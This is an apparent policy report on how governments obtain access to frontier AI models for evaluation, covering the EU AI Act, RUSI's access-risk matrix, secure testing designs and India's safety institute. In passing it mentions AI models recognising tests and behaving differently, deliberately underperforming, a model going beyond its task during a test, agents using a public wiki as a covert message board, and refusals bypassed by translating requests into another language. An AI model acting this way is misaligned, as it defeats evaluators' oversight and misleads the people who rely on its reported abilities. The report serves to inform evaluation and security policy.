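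On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency did not have Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier.

Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that this access was explicitly limited to defensive purposes. ENISA could look for flaws in European systems, but the EU gained no right to publish an evaluation of the model like the one from Britain's institute in April. Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to demand access, but the Commission did not use it here. The Next Web presents the episode as an early example of the Act working and credits Article 55, but that article sets out providers' duties.

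The prospect of that power may still have helped, though the Commission hasn't said whether it did. OpenAI's behaviour suggests that a company's willingness mattered more. ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its 3 September release, under the same law that applied to Anthropic.

### Limits of a right that depends on a market

The AI Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market. If a developer sells a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the AI Office has a weak claim to test it, even if it is the most dangerous model available. Attackers can still use a model against a European hospital when it isn't sold in Europe. A developer might also delay its European launch to put off an evaluation, and the rest of the world would then have the model before the AI Office did.

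It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing or uses only internally. The summer's incidents raised this question, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the answer. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out several readings under which the Act would still cover models in internal use, along with the objections to them. The dispute matters a great deal for pre-deployment access, because the model is not yet on any market at that stage. Providers must tell the Commission once they realise that a model in development will be among the most advanced, so the Commission should at least learn that the model exists.

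The Commission could respond to a refusal by fining the company or barring its other models from Europe. A ban would also hurt European users, so the Commission would presumably save it for something worse than a late or incomplete answer. A legal order from Washington would be harder to deal with. The developer would then face the same dilemma as under a British testing law, except that leaving Europe would cost it much more.

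Companies may also be more guarded with a regulator than with an adviser. Britain's institute offers developers free expertise and can't fine them, whereas the AI Office can use what it learns in a case against the provider. Under the implementing regulation, documents that one company volunteers for a Commission case against another can also go into the case file, where the accused company's outside lawyers may read them under confidentiality terms.

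There isn't much evidence yet on how strong this effect is. The shortcomings of the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered fit the theory, but they could have other causes. However, Virkkunen said the August requests skipped some developers because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, which gives companies a reason to be forthcoming. The Act also obliges them to report some things that they might never tell an adviser. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board.

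For governments outside the EU, the most important gap may be the lack of a requirement to publish findings. In comments on the draft regulation, Uuk asked for published summaries of findings, evaluation periods long enough for complex models, and explicit access to versions without safeguards. The final text contains none of these, although employee-level access may cover the last. The AI Office could find that a model is dangerous, negotiate a fix with its developer and never publish the evidence. Kenyan officials, for example, would then have to trust the EU as they now have to trust the United States.

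### Who could copy it

No other government outside the leading powers had a comparable law in force by mid-2026, judging by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The study covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence as markets or rule-makers. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the four areas it examines: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all the evaluation bodies lack the power to act on their findings. This could change, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers in the sample.

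Other states could easily copy the wording of Article 92, but the strength of their threat to enforce it would depend on how much a developer would lose by leaving their market. Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, doubts that even the EU can carry out such a threat. He argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that middle powers should concentrate on how their own societies use AI. The EU's slow start lends some support to his view, although four months is a short time for a new regulator.

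Other states might hope to benefit from the EU's law without passing their own, because companies sometimes adopt European standards worldwide. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether companies will do this with AI. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full paperwork only in Europe, which suggests they won't. But some safety measures change the model itself, and making a separate version for each market is expensive, so those measures could spread. Evaluation access looks more like the paperwork, because giving the AI Office a model's weights doesn't give them to Brazil. Brazil benefits only if the developer fixes the model everywhere or the AI Office shares what it found.

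Smaller markets could try legislating together. Suppose a developer makes $30 million a year in each of five countries, and a full evaluation costs it $40 million. If only one country demanded an evaluation, the developer would leave that country. If all five accepted a single shared evaluation, the developer would spend $40 million to keep $150 million, so it should stay. If each insisted on its own evaluation, the total cost would rise to $200 million and the developer would leave all five. The countries would therefore need to share the testing as well as the law, with one body that receives the model and one set of security rules.

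They would also need to agree on which models the law covers. That could take a while, since three-quarters of the binding instruments that Schwab and colleagues found don't define general-purpose AI. Every state would then have to keep applying the law, and a government whose banks and hospitals relied on a model would be tempted to exempt it when the developer threatened to leave. The EU reduces this problem by having the Commission enforce the rules for all 27 members, but few other groups of states have given a common body that much authority.

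A less ambitious law could require any developer whose model the EU has evaluated to share the results, in confidence, with the other countries where it sells the model. This would cost the developer far less than another round of testing, so even a country with a fairly small market might be able to insist on it. But the AI Office would have to complete an evaluation first.

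## What it costs in security to admit more evaluators

Any law or treaty that gave more states the right to test frontier models would also give more people access to those models. Nobody can recall a stolen model, so developers have reason to be careful. But the security risk depends on the kind of access at least as much as on the number of people who have it.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

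Hurel and colleagues tried to match each kind of access with the risks it creates. They consulted 39 experts, some in three online workshops between October and December 2025 and others separately. Google paid for the project. According to RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce*, the sessions were closed and invitation-only, and the members included staff of Google, Google DeepMind, METR, Irregular and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Google, which would have to grant access, therefore helped to judge how dangerous access is, although evaluators who want more access also took part.

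The study covers only closed models evaluated by private evaluation companies and independent researchers. It leaves out government regulators and doesn't discuss evaluators from states that the developer's own government distrusts. This is a large gap for excluded states, because a developer can sue a private evaluator that breaks its contract but can do little if a foreign government orders its own institute to hand over what it learned. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of a May 2026 event, records a call for broader participation beyond Western institutions.

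Hurel and colleagues sort the risks into seven categories:

- **Model theft**: someone gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction**: someone learns enough about how the developer made the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation**: someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor.
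- **Safeguard bypass**: someone gets round the safety controls without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure**: someone leaks sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise**: an outsider steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence**: an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends, and someone exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the others, but rate it separately. A high rating means that the attack would be much harder without that kind of access. Medium means that the access helps, and low means that it contributes little or only indirectly. The study's summary counts six types of access, but the matrix has eight rows:

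| Type of access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Bypass | Theft, weaponisation, credentials, persistence | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, bypass, weaponisation, credentials | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation, bypass, weaponisation, persistence | Theft, accidental exposure, credentials | – |
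| Configuration | – | Bypass, accidental exposure, credentials, persistence | Manipulation |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, credentials | Bypass |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, bypass, credentials | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Tools and outside connections | Persistence | Bypass | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Credentials, persistence | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, bypass |

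Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, and queries and evaluation results the least dangerous overall. But they give results a high rating for accidental exposure, because results can reveal a model's known weaknesses. A government that asks only for the full test report, as Byrne did in Britain, is therefore still asking for sensitive information.

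There is little evidence about how often such incidents happen, and a high rating is not an estimate of their frequency. In the clearest case of research access going wrong, Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, with few restrictions, and the whole model ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Most of the study's other examples involve no evaluator. They include a former Google employee whom prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets, and thieves who took login tokens from a chatbot supplier. Companies disclose few incidents, so the lack of known leaks by evaluators is only mildly reassuring.

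The matrix mostly leaves out harm caused by the model's own behaviour. Yet that was the problem when Mythos 5 went beyond its task in the British institute's test, although nobody stole or leaked anything. A newer institute with fewer staff could easily make a similar mistake, so a developer has reason to ask how an evaluator will contain its tests as well as how it will keep secrets.

### What deeper access lets an evaluator find

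*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers the benefits of external access as well as the risks. It divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time.

An evaluator with no access before release has to test the commercial product, whose safeguards can hide what the model can do and whose query limits may leave too few results to support a conclusion. Black-box access before release helps a great deal if the developer also switches off the filters, shows the model's written reasoning, and supplies a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. The evaluator can then tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. But evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and black-box methods have a poor record of finding backdoors. Participants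 at RUSI's event said that queries alone reveal less than they used to, because newer models may recognise a test and behave differently.

Grey-box access can include the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question 2% of the time. An evaluator who sees only outputs would have to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can see the 2% after one query. But the same probabilities can also help someone work out the model's size and parts of its architecture, which developers keep secret.

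White-box access gives evaluators the best chance of catching a model that is deliberately underperforming, because they can examine its internal states and change them to see what happens. It also gives them the most material for reverse engineering. The evidence for its value comes from open models. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on closed models as of January 2026.

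Developers can also share information, in varying detail, about training data, deployment settings, safeguards and their own test results. For internal tests, they might share anything from an assurance that their results don't contradict the evaluator's, which OpenAI once gave METR, to full transcripts, which may contain hazardous details.

Time is often the scarcest of the three. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with one to three weeks to find only obvious problems, because that is too little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

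Plenty of one part of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with the entire training dataset would still struggle to find a backdoor using outputs alone, and one with only four days wouldn't have time to read the documents. A state negotiating for access should therefore ask for all three parts.

The two studies differ on how dangerous grey-box access is. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer it today without significant security risks. Their version includes fine-tuning, in which the evaluator trains the model further on its own data. Hurel and colleagues put fine-tuning in their riskiest category, changing the model's internals. Much of this disagreement goes away if the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it afterwards. No customer would use that copy, so a backdoor in it couldn't hurt them. But the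 evaluator might still learn how to weaken the model's safeguards.

### Designs that reduce the risk

The simplest protection is to keep the model on the developer's servers. Evaluators send in their tests and get back outputs, and some grey-box and white-box tools can work the same way, returning measurements of the model's internals without releasing the weights. This design would have prevented the LLaMA leak. Its weakness is that the developer can see the tests unless it is made to turn off logging, which the European Commission can require. But Hurel and colleagues recommend logging sessions and reviewing query patterns, since that is how a developer would notice a thief or a dishonest evaluator. A neutral third party could perhaps hold the logs and open them only if something went wrong.

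A supervised testing room gives evaluators deeper access at a site the developer controls. Other industries already use document rooms, escorts and staff screening for outside inspectors. Evaluators can take away only their approved notes and what they remember. They could still reveal confidential information from memory, particularly when the same people inspect several rival companies.

A secure enclave is meant to hide the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer. It is a sealed part of a computer's hardware that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The two sides first agree on a program that will run the tests and release only certain results. The hardware produces a signed record of the program it has loaded. Each side checks this record before the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted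 tests. The program then runs the tests and releases the agreed results.

Charnock and colleagues expect that enclaves must become more efficient at very large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale, and note that all parties still have to be online at the same time. Hurel and colleagues warn of side-channel attacks on computing hardware, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Both sides also have to trust the company that made the chip.

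Vetting and time limits can strengthen any of these designs. Hurel and colleagues suggest security screening for staff, a check of the evaluator's defences before access begins, and logins that expire automatically. Automatic expiry takes little effort and reduces the risks from stolen logins and forgotten accounts, which make most other attacks easier. It also works for longer evaluations, because a login can expire after 20 business days as reliably as after five.

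Evaluators from an excluded state are harder to vet. The study suggests varying access by security clearance, but a civil servant from a non-allied country is unlikely to get American clearance. It also suggests requiring evaluators to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. That is sensible, but a state evaluator would also need permission to tell its own government.

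Developers have already given trusted governments some of this access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues report no leak from this. Such work can also produce benefits quickly, as the British institute's testing of GPT-5 did.

### Checking a cyber finding from Jakarta

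Suppose an American developer and the American testing centre announce that an unreleased model broke into a simulated company network in 80% of attempts. Indonesia, which has no defence treaty with the United States, wants to check the result before it tells its banks to spend heavily on cyber defences. Its evaluators build their own test network, and the model breaks into it in five of ten attempts.

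If the true rate on that network were 80%, the evaluators would see five or fewer successes only about 3% of the time. The Americans may have exaggerated, the Indonesian network may be harder to break into, or the Indonesian scaffolding may be worse. How likely the evaluators are to find out which explanation is right depends on the design.

If Indonesia's evaluators send queries to the developer's servers, they can read the transcript of every failed run. They might discover that their own software cut the model off too early, and fix it. They can't be sure that they are testing the same model as the Americans, or that the results show its full ability. The transcripts are the most sensitive thing they have. The transcript of a successful run records how to break into a network, and it would sit on a computer in Jakarta, where Indonesia's intelligence service could ask for it and another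 country's could steal it. A thief with an evaluator's login could also use the model, possibly with its safeguards off, until the developer noticed. The developer, in turn, learns what Indonesia tests for, and if the test network copies a real bank's, the developer also learns something about the bank.

If evaluators work in a supervised room at the developer's offices, the transcripts never leave the building. Two Indonesian evaluators could spend a month there, compare the original American runs with their own, and use tools to check for deliberate underperformance. They would probably learn more this way than under either of the other designs, and would go home with an agreed summary and some general ideas about how the model attacks. The obstacles are mostly political. The evaluators would need American visas and perhaps an export licence, since the June 2026 directive barred foreigners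 from even using two models. Their colleagues in Jakarta would then have to trust two people who had worked on the developer's machines under its supervision.

With an enclave, Indonesia could keep its test secret. The signed record could also show that the weights matched those in the American test, provided the Americans had published a digital fingerprint of them. But if the agreed output is only a score, the evaluators learn, for example, that the model succeeded five times out of ten, but not why it failed. The program could be set to release more, such as how far each attempt got, but each extra detail could also leak. A hacking test is also hard to run inside an enclave, because the model needs a whole network to attack. The chip would probably be American, so Indonesia would still depend on an American company, though not the one whose model it was testing.

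Queries on the developer's servers look like the best starting point for this job. The developer could keep the transcripts on a server where evaluators can read them but not copy them in bulk, and invite the evaluators for a short visit to examine the failures. An enclave is much better suited to a long list of secret questions with clear right answers.

### When the finding itself is dangerous

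These designs protect the model and the test, but they help less when the conclusion itself is dangerous to share. For example, anyone who learns that a particular encryption method has a flaw knows where to start looking for it, even without seeing the proof.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the US government. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and did not name the affected systems. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. They also moved up their own switch to those standards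 from several years away to the first half of 2027. That may be the most informative part of the statement for an outsider, because the switch is expensive and the companies would have little reason to rush it if they thought the problem was minor.

The US government had issued its own warning three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods, without saying that anyone had broken them. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, cited the American advisory when it urged British organisations to act. Governments elsewhere had to decide whether to speed up an expensive replacement of their encryption based on a few public paragraphs. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how mixed messages that week left even cybersecurity experts struggling to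 judge the threat.

*Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an Axios report on private talks between AI companies, the NSA and the American testing center, which had begun in the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the administration asked them to pause the work. Officials feared that China would steal it. Axios also reported that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If that is right, the United States has acted on findings of risk that other governments may not have heard of or checked.

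Anthropic was much more open with another set of cryptographic results, which concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the post-quantum standards. On 16 November it showed them to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers. Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The group advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards. Because Anthropic published the results, a government with cryptographers could check the group's reasoning, and one without them could still follow its advice.

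The comparison makes openness look a little better than it is, since Anthropic could safely publish an attack that nobody can carry out. The reviewers were also a fairly narrow group. CIRG lists 21 members, mostly at American institutions, with a few in Singapore, Switzerland, France and Germany. But the group asked AI companies to share which systems had resisted attack and how much effort the companies had spent on each. This would help excluded states even when a finding has to stay secret, because a country choosing new encryption needs that information. Attackers could learn something from which systems were missing from the list, though probably less than if the companies named the broken ones.

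### How small should the circle be?

One argument for keeping the circle of evaluators small is that each added evaluator raises the chance of a leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, five evaluators have about a 5% chance of at least one leak and fifty have about a 39% chance. These figures are illustrative, and the real risk may grow faster, because a spy will look for the weakest evaluator and the fiftieth to join will probably be less secure than the fifth. Evaluators may also have to keep a cryptographic secret for years. The US government has given its agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum standards, and poorer countries may take longer.

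A state evaluator can also cause harm without leaking anything. Its government could quietly pass a finding to its own spies and use it against others, while keeping every confidentiality promise that outsiders can check. An enclave can't prevent this if it outputs the finding. A small circle of evaluators also makes it easier for companies and officials to agree on what to disclose and when. Segal, in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, called the coordination between the AI companies and the US government a positive sign.

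These are good reasons for caution, but the arithmetic assumes that every evaluator holds the same secrets. Fifty evaluators who each receive a score may be much less dangerous than five who hold the model's weights. Secrets can also be stolen from the AI companies themselves, however few evaluators there are. Constantin cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers, and a capable spy service might well target them directly, which excluding Indonesian evaluators would not prevent.

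Secrecy may not last long either. Two companies separately found cryptographic weaknesses, which suggests that others could too. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy is valuable mainly because it gives defenders time, and they will use that time only if they believe the warning. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a government suspects the Americans of exaggerating and waits a year to act, adversaries can collect another year of its data, including whatever its allies and trading partners have sent it.

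The case for admitting more evaluators seems stronger for ordinary evaluations, because developers can widen access considerably without releasing the model weights. Access to findings like the cryptographic ones needs to be more limited. Companies could tell every government how serious the problem is and what to replace, but show the method only to a small group of vetted specialists from several regions, who would publish a joint judgement.

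An excluded state may also be able to check such a claim without seeing the method. Its cryptographers could create a new key, too long for any known attack to break, and challenge the company to recover the secret half. Chemical weapons inspectors test laboratories in a similar way, with blind samples. The company would have to reveal which system it could break, but not how. It would also need enough computing power to run the attack, and according to Axios, the companies have so far concluded only that they could plausibly break encryption if they had enough.

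## India's attempt to build an institute and obtain access

India has tried to set up its own testing institute and to obtain access to restricted American models. With both, it could check a claim like the one in the Jakarta example for itself. By early December 2026, it had 13 funded research projects, an institute that officials had apparently not yet formally established, and access to Anthropic's Mythos for its national cyber agency. As far as is publicly known, it had no right to evaluate a frontier model and publish the results.

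### A hub and many spokes

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design. The hub sits inside the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, and the spokes are universities, research bodies and companies that each take on a project. The mission had chosen eight projects by then. It picked five more from over 400 proposals in October 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office.

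This design lets the government use experts who already have jobs and laboratories, and it suits a country with so many languages. It is less suited to testing a frontier model before release, which takes one team with secure computers and permission to use the model. That team may have only a week or two. The projects also focus on other subjects, which Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* lists as bias, explainability, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment. These subjects are worthwhile, but building a good deepfake detector doesn't show a university whether a model can break into a power company's network.

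The focus was partly deliberate, since the government wanted research based on Indian data and social conditions. Indian experts had also disagreed about whether to have an institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that some saw it as a bridge between richer and poorer countries, while others in industry and government wondered whether it would become another regulatory bureaucracy.

The institute has a very small budget. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), from the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the mission's five-year total as ₹10,371.92 crore, a little over $1 billion (a crore is ten million). Safe & Trusted AI, the part of the mission that includes the institute, gets ₹20.46 crore, or roughly $2 million. That is about 0.2% of the total and a fifth of the mission's allowance for overheads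 and contingencies. If the 13 projects shared the money equally, each would get about ₹1.6 crore, leaving nothing for a director, staff or a secure laboratory.

The mission as a whole has also spent slowly. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) puts its spending at ₹19 crore in the 2024–25 financial year. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, cut that to ₹800 crore during the year, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital rights group Access Now said in ThePrint's *Budget 2026 allocates Rs 1,000 crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2026) that the government had come to describe the institute as "virtual" and that its spending on the institute was unclear.

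### Does the institute exist?

The Hindustan Times published an opinion article, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), on 1 October, 20 months after the minister had announced an institute. About a week earlier, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) had reported that the government had already established the institute, and Nadkarni had written the same in August.

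Official sources are inconsistent too. In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) listed the institute among the new bodies that the country's AI guidelines recommended establishing. A month later, the government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described it as already operating.

The best evidence is a job advert, IndiaAI's *Director*, which invited applications by 2 June 2026 for a contractual post at the head of the institute. The new director would finalise the institute's scope of work, set up its partnerships and recruit its researchers and engineers, which suggests that most of this was still to be done. On 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said the mission intended to add to its 13 projects once the institute had been formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of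 AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

India has a research programme that carries the institute's name, but as of that date the government had not formally created the institute. It doesn't appear to have published a staff count, a separate budget or any test of a frontier model. The Hindustan Times writer was right that India still needed a body to test models, even though the government had been funding AI safety research for more than a year.

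The mission's chief executive post was vacant until June 2026, when the government gave it to the head of the national identity authority as an additional job, according to IndianMandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026). An opinion article in ThePrint argues that India's technology missions lack permanent technical staff and contract outside experts as needed. That would be a particular problem for an evaluation institute, because its staff get better at drawing out a model's abilities by testing one model after another.

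### The pursuit of Mythos

India had more success in getting access to a model. The IT ministry and Nasscom, the software industry's trade body, began seeking access to Mythos in the weeks after Anthropic revealed it in April. In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, its scheme for using the model defensively. Fewer than ten were Indian, from both government and the private sector, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Neither Anthropic nor the Indian organisations disclosed their names.

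The American directive against foreign users came days later. It named Mythos 5, but the Indian organisations had joined to use the earlier Mythos Preview, and it isn't clear whether they kept their access. India still had to negotiate after Washington lifted the directive. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said that India was talking to its American counterparts about Glasswing so that it could "stress-test our systems". Ten days later he still described US export restrictions as a hurdle.

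Meanwhile the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cyber agency, set up an isolated "war room" where staff used other models to look for and fix flaws in software code and to work out secure procedures. Krishnan called this a "dry run" for Mythos.

In early November officials confirmed that CERT-In had access to Mythos. The agency would start with limited data in an isolated environment and widen the work only if the early experiments proved useful, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. One ministry source said "the cure should not be worse than the problem". This caution makes sense, because a tool that finds flaws in government software also produces a list of ways to attack it, but it slows work with a model that changes quickly. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 within a week of the news,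 and it isn't publicly known which version CERT-In received.

### Sixty to seventy per cent of what?

In July Krishnan gave a figure for how well India could manage without Mythos, and the news agency IANS reported it in two different ways. After his speech on 3 July, *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), an IANS story carried by Prokerala, reported that existing models could do 60 to 70 per cent of the cybersecurity testing. On 13 July, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), also from IANS, reported that substitutes for Mythos offered 60 to 70 per cent of its capabilities.

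These claims are quite different. Suppose CERT-In has 100 programs to check. If existing models can do 65% of the testing, the agency can check 65 programs properly now and leave the other 35 for Mythos. If instead the models have 65% of Mythos's ability, the agency can run them on all 100 programs but will miss flaws in many of them. It won't know which ones, so a clean result would be much less reassuring.

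IANS paraphrased Krishnan both times, so his exact words are uncertain, and he may have made two separate estimates. The July 3 version is easier to understand, since officials can count the tests on a list, but there is no obvious scale on which one model has 65% of another's ability. Either way, the number must have been rough, because CERT-In didn't yet have Mythos to compare with its substitutes.

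### Was any of this evaluation access?

The June access came through Glasswing, so it was for defensive use. Krishnan's negotiations were also aimed at defensive use, as was the war room, which tested Indian code rather than the models.

The November case is slightly less clear. Free Press Journal reports that CERT-In would focus on understanding the model's capabilities and risks before considering wider use. That is a kind of evaluation, and a careful agency could learn a good deal from it, such as whether Mythos reports flaws that don't exist or is much better with some programming languages than others. But officials described the access as a way to strengthen India's cyber defences. They did not mention permission to attack the model's safeguards, access to a version without them, or a right to publish a judgement. Other organisations had also had access to Mythos for months, so CERT-In's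 findings could not have affected the original decision to release it. India's position is therefore close to that of the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The safety institute, which is supposed to do the evaluations, seems to have had no part in this. India could ask Anthropic to let a few of the institute's researchers work inside CERT-In's isolated environment and publish overall scores. This would add little security risk, because the model is already in that environment and would stay there.

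### Testing in Indian languages

India's most distinctive contribution so far concerns language. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges by AI developers. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* names four Indian participants, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, and mentions unnamed global frontier companies.

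The participants promised to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures by working with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise. They remain free to choose their own tools and evaluation methods.

That freedom leaves the companies in control of how the tests are designed. A developer could keep its promise by writing a Hindi test itself and running it privately. The pledges, at least as reported, set no deadline and do not require companies to open a model to anyone. Rai notes in *India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the summit's wider declaration was not binding either. India gained a public promise that it can remind the companies of, and possibly some useful data.

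AI4Bharat, a laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, is building IndicLLMSuite, a set of benchmarks for safety and ability in Indian settings. Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026) gives the example of scams that use UPI, India's instant payment system, or one-time passwords. The researchers want to know whether Western models recognise these scams and flag suspicious requests involving Aadhaar, the national identity number. They also test whether models can answer ordinary questions about licences and government schemes. As of June 2026, the suite was unreleased and had no public results.

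In a simple version of the scam test, researchers could collect 100 real scam messages and 100 genuine messages from banks, prepare each in English and Tamil, and ask the model whether each message is safe to act on. Suppose the model catches 90 of the scams in English but only 70 in Tamil. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large, so the model probably protects Tamil speakers less well. The genuine messages are needed because a model that calls everything a scam would catch all 100 scams and be useless. Fluent speakers should also check the scoring, since an international joint test had scoring errors in Hindi and Telugu.

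Language tests can also help identify frontier risks. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in English but agrees in Odia, attackers everywhere can translate their requests into Odia. Indian evaluators are well placed to find such gaps and could offer their findings to developers in return for access. But they would also need cyber expertise to judge whether the model's answers would really help an attacker.

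Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". He may have overstated this, but work such as AI4Bharat's had evidently not yet convinced him otherwise.

### A law that hasn't arrived

India could also demand access by law. In December 2025 the government still preferred to rely on existing laws, according to Nadkarni, but on 9 July 2026 Krishnan said it would begin consulting on AI regulation and drafting it. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reported that the framework would focus on safety, security, skills and a "human-first" approach, with industry playing a key role in regulation. The paper was still overdue on 6 December. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as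 consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that day that the IT ministry had blamed recent developments in advanced models. The delay came during the worldwide worry about AI and encryption.

Nobody outside government can yet say whether the paper will propose a right to test models. Two industry figures quoted by Business Standard in September disagree about whether India needs one. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured wants an independent regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay releases. Chetan Mangalwedhe of TalentiFi-X would keep the rules voluntary for models and make them binding where companies use AI in areas such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services. Mangalwedhe says he would change his mind if an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale, or if a system in use in India caused systemic harm.

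Mangalwedhe's approach is easier to enforce, because an Indian bank can't leave India to avoid it. It would also catch many of the problems Indians are most likely to meet. But a test of a bank's lending software reveals little about whether the underlying model can help someone attack the bank. And if India waits for systemic harm before it demands access, its evaluators will have to start learning during a crisis.

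For now the ministry favours rules for individual sectors, arguing that a strict general framework would burden everyone. The telecoms regulator, for example, has proposed that operators adopt board-approved AI policies, set up safety committees and report serious incidents. None of those duties gives an evaluator access to a model. A sector regulator could perhaps require banks or telecoms operators to buy AI only from developers that accept testing by the institute. A developer that refused could lose valuable customers, but not the whole Indian market.

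### Market, talent and means

The case that India has leverage starts with its size. In evidence to the parliamentary committee, the IT ministry reported more than 900 million internet users, which makes India the world's second-largest online market, and claimed the second-largest pool of highly skilled AI workers. Developers want those users and recruits. But many Indian users presumably don't pay, which weakens any threat to close the market. India's pursuit of Mythos is also only modest evidence of leverage. CERT-In got the model about seven months after Anthropic revealed it, later than the EU's agency did, and Krishnan said the process required agreement from both Washington and Anthropic.

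Shrivastava wants India and other countries to take part in the consultations that shape AI safety rules, instead of leaving them to the United States and China. India's size gives it a claim to a place, but it would have more to contribute if it had its own test results, especially on the dangers the two leading powers are discussing.

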